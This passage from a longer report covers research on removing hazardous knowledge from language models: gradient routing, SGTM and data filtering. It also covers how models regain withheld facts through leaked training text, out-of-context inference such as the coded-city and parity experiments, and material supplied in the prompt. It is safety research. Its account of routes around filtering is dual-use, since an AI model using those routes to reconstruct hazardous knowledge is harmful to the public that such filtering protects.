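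A developer with a finished model can't simply apply the masking rule and continue training, either. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried this on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. After the researchers deleted the parts set aside for the hazardous material, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP. The rule had kept new learning out of the original sub-networks but had not removed the knowledge already stored there. The paper's own method adds steps to move this knowledge out, and removes more of it.

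Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models. It is also unknown how fine-tuning a GRAM model to follow instructions, as every commercial developer would, affects the separation. Fine-tuning on conversations that touch on virology could teach the core some of the subject.

### Knowledge that two subjects share

No choice of masks can fully separate two subjects that depend on the same knowledge. If virology and vaccine design both depend on how a virus enters a cell, the model can store that fact in the core, where it remains after the virology module is deleted, or in the virology module, where deletion also makes it unavailable for vaccine design. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could make this tradeoff more efficient.

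Training can still change how entangled two subjects are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained models with SGTM for varying shares of the training steps. Models trained with more SGTM steps represented biology more separately, and unlearning did less damage to their other abilities. SGTM might therefore be useful as preparation for unlearning, even for a developer who doesn't want to delete any weights during training.

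All of these methods also need text that somebody can label by subject. Of Roland and colleagues' modules, the Lisp one is closest to a skill, and Lisp code is easy to recognise. There are no such easily recognised files for planning an experiment. Nor could a developer train an ordinary network and label its parts afterwards, because ordinary networks don't keep their skills in neatly separable parts.

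Outside the Wikipedia experiment, researchers have done little testing on the subjects most closely related to the one removed. Roland and colleagues measured general performance on web pages, code and papers combined, so even a serious loss in immunology would barely affect the result.

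## Working out what the training data left out

Data filtering and gradient routing both depend on someone recognising which text is about the unwanted subject. A model can still learn the subject without that text. Any filter misses some passages, and related facts that the developer kept may imply the ones removed. A user can also put the missing material in the prompt and rely on the model's general skill to use it, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they gave filtered models the abstracts of biology papers.

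### French in an English corpus

An early example of leaked text is the French that GPT-2 picked up from English documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues built the training data from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) includes some of the French they found there. One writer says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds "I'm not a fool" in brackets. Another quotes a Canadian politician in French and then translates the quotation.

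Most of these scraps of French come with a translation, because the writers were addressing English readers. To predict the translation, a model has to learn something about what the French means, so it learns more from a few such lines than from the same amount of plain French. Newspapers often explain technical terms in the same way. Larger versions of the model did better on the researchers' tests, which included translating French into English, so a leak that is harmless in a small model may matter in a larger one.

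### Finding a city from its distances

GPT-2 could learn some French from the French text in its training data, even if no document was about French. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that no training document states.

The researchers gave five large cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city to predict how far and in which direction each one lay from other places. Nearly all the cities named in the examples were at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that no single distance would identify it. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure memorised in pretraining.

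One example puts City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. That fits Paris, but it fits Conakry, the capital of Guinea, equally well, along with everywhere else on a large circle. Another example puts the city 11,800 km from Santiago. Conakry is only about 7,700 km from Santiago, so it can't be the answer. In general, if the hidden city has latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, its distance from a known city at $\varphi_i$ and $\lambda_i$ is

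$$d_i = R\arccos\left(\sin\varphi\sin\varphi_i + \cos\varphi\cos\varphi_i\cos(\lambda-\lambda_i)\right),$$

where $R$ is the radius of the Earth. There are only two unknowns, so three exact distances would normally be enough. With the added errors it takes more, but the 500 known cities in the data should fix the position to within roughly 10 km.

After training, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which city the code stood for. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without reasoning in steps. It named the right city 56% of the time. Knowing only the five possible cities and guessing among them would have given a score of 20%. As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model named each city when they asked about a randomly chosen code. The trained models consistently beat this baseline.

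The models could also use the answer. When asked to pick a common food of City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from countries near France, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. This takes two steps, from the code to the country and from the country to the dish, and the fine-tuning data stated neither.

A plausible explanation is that GPT-3.5 had already learned roughly how far Paris is from hundreds of places, so the easiest way to lower the loss on thousands of distances at once was to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris. Everything else it had learned about Paris would then apply to City 50337 too. Alternatively, the model may have memorised the distances and worked out the city only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when they put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt.

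Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite with isolated facts, which models used better when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. But GPT-3.5 wasn't allowed to reason in steps here either. A current model that could work through the geometry would probably do much better with the distances in the prompt.

### Why the hidden city had to be famous

The experiment made the inference easier than it would be in ordinary text. Every prompt began by telling the model that it worked for a GPS company that gives real cities code numbers, which revealed that there was a city to find. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. It had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France, though it could tell Paris from London.

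An ideal reasoner would combine the measurements with its prior expectations using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{city} \mid d_1,\dots,d_n) \propto P(\text{city})\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(d_i \mid \text{city}).$$

Istanbul may start with a much higher $P(\text{city})$ because people write about it more. But the two cities are about 350 km apart, so errors of up to 200 km couldn't make them look alike for long, and the product would soon be higher for Ankara. The models gave too much weight to the prior. This bias is somewhat reassuring for a developer who withholds hazardous facts, because such a fact is more likely to resemble Ankara, an obscure possibility among several better-known ones.

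The models' knowledge of the city also had gaps. GPT-3.5's estimates of the distance from the hidden city to faraway places were off by 283 km on average, but its errors were larger for places within 2,000 km. The training data contained almost no distances that short, and the models probably had trouble producing them. So a model could say that City 50337 was Paris and still give a poor estimate of its distance from a nearby city.

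### Coins, functions and hidden bits

In a second task, each training example depended on a single flip of one of four coins. Two of the coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. For half of the models the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and for the other half 80%. One flip says almost nothing about which. Over $n$ flips, the share of heads typically differs from the true probability $p$ by

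$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.04 after 122 flips. The halfway point between the two possibilities is 0.05 from each, and 122 turns out to be the number of flips needed to choose correctly 90% of the time. The models saw 1,500 per coin.

When asked whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100, every model preferred 80, but the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly identify which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. GPT-3.5 could identify which side a coin favoured but couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 did well at both. Both exaggerated the bias, giving the favoured side of an 80% coin a probability of about 97%, and nobody knows why.

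The third task used 19 simple functions with meaningless six-letter names. Each training example gave a function's name and an input number, and the model had to predict the output. Afterwards GPT-3.5 could write correct Python definitions of most of the functions, though it did poorly on those that both multiply and add, such as $3x+2$. The results were erratic. It defined $x-1$ correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define $x+5$, often answering $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead. Yet in a separate experiment it could define $x+883$. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including noise.

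The models could also work backwards from an output to the input, although the training examples always gave the input first. Berglund and colleagues' models could hardly ever reverse a fact. Reversing a function is different from reversing an isolated fact about a film director, because a model that has worked out that a function adds 14 can subtract 14 using arithmetic it learned in pretraining.

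All these tasks gave a name to the thing the model had to discover. In a variant without names, each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, and the model later had to say which two functions the data came from. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it identified the two functions only somewhat more often than the baseline.

The task with most bearing on filtering concerns hidden variables that are each 0 or 1. The training examples say only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. GPT-3.5 put an average probability of 80% on the correct value of a variable, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that one document states that $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ is odd and another that $X_2 + X_3$ is even. If the variables were set by tossing fair coins, neither document gives any information about $X_1$, but together they show that it is 1. Writing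 $A$ and $B$ for the two statements and $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(A;X_1) = I(B;X_1) = 0, \qquad I(A,B;X_1) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

A filter that judges one document at a time would correctly find nothing about $X_1$ in either of them and keep both.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4 drew better conclusions than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage was in using what it had learned. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but OpenAI may also have built and fine-tuned the two models differently. Both models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how much better they would do.

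Later work has extended the finding to other kinds of hidden information. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow a pattern in their choices, such as always taking the riskier of two options. In some circumstances the models could then report the pattern and call themselves risky.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises evidence that models also learn more from a source whose claims agree with the rest of the training data than from one whose claims conflict with it. If a developer planted false statements to hide a fact, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with false biology, a capable model might therefore learn to discount those statements.

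Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could reconstruct dangerous knowledge, which would take far more complicated inferences than identifying a city. The training data in their experiments contained only relevant evidence, whereas in ordinary pretraining such evidence is scattered among unrelated documents. But they noted that pretraining data is also more varied, which could make inference easier.

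### A model trained on text from before 1931

A harder test withholds a much larger body of knowledge and uses pretraining from scratch. Several groups have trained "vintage" language models, which learn only from old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest they know of, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. (Radford also worked on GPT-2 and the medical filtering experiments.)

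For comparison, Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on web pages. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's download page, the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of training compute. They performed similarly on tests of language understanding and on tests with numbers, so Talkie learned these skills without anything written since 1930. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, as expected, since some of the questions concern things that didn't exist yet. Leaving out those questions roughly halved the gap.

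Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the quality of the text. All of it had to be transcribed from paper, and ordinary transcription software makes many errors on old print. In a separate experiment, models trained on that software's output did only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The comparison with the twin therefore can't show exactly how much talkie lost because of the missing subjects.

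### Python from examples in the prompt

Levine and colleagues tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They used pairs of old-text and modern models of several sizes. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from HumanEval. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, so even a very unreliable model could pass.

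Even so, the models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones. They improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive answer, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions, but a one-character change is weak evidence for that.

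The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested made much better use of their prompts than Talkie did, but they still knew plenty of ordinary biology and only had to infer answers from the supplied abstract. Talkie knew no subject close to programming and had to write something new. How much a prompt can make up for missing training seems to depend on how much the model knows about neighbouring subjects, as well as on the difficulty of the task.

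### Text from after the cutoff

Later text got into the training data even though most publications carry a date, which makes a cutoff date look much easier to enforce than a ban on a subject. Some modern documents had the wrong date attached, and some old books had new introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to screen each document for short word sequences that would be out of place before 1931, but it missed some of the later text.

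They discovered this by asking about later events. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his laws, although it dated one, the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, to 1935. The 13-billion-weight model could also give some correct details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Questions like these are a good check for leaks because nobody could deduce the names of Roosevelt's laws from the newspapers of 1930.

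A few questions can easily miss a leak, however. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Someone who saw only those answers would conclude that the filter had worked.

Modern knowledge can also get in after pretraining. The researchers took talkie's first examples of good answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books, but then used Claude models to grade its replies and hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this inevitably made its behaviour more modern. After reinforcement learning, the smaller version wrote in lists, like a web article. The researchers also avoided some newer transcription systems because these use language models and tended to insert modern facts into the old pages.

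Leaks make it hard to tell whether talkie can infer anything about the years after 1930. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(\text{description}),$$

where $B$ is the length of the description in bytes. Surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Perhaps the model could anticipate the 1930s and 1940s from what came before, but these are also the decades from which text is known to have leaked.

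A harder test would be whether such a model can make a later discovery by itself. Levine and colleagues mention Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, and they note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Even one later physics textbook in the training data would spoil that experiment. Levine and colleagues report no results yet.

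### What a better filter would close

Of the ways a model can learn about a withheld subject, leaked text is the only one that a better filter directly prevents. Talkie's developers are working on more advanced classifiers, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that even modest reductions in labelling errors would help. But removing all the leaked text is hard. Talkie's developers had an exact definition of what to exclude, which hazardous biology lacks, and they still let in some material about the 1940s.

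Better recognition of the forbidden subject does not stop a model from inferring a missing fact, because the documents that imply the fact may not mention it. To hide the identity of City 50337, a developer would have to remove enough of the distances, which are ordinary geographical facts. With a real subject, most of the supporting facts belong to the retain domain, so removing them would also remove useful knowledge. The developer would first have to work out which combinations of facts allow the inference. So far, experiments have shown models making only fairly simple inferences of this kind, from concentrated evidence, so leaks are the more pressing problem for current filters.

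Filtering the training data can't stop a user from supplying the missing material in the prompt, where a model that can read and reason can use it. Removing the neighbouring subjects as well would make the material harder for the model to use, as talkie's attempts at Python suggest, but the model would then be of little use in those subjects too.
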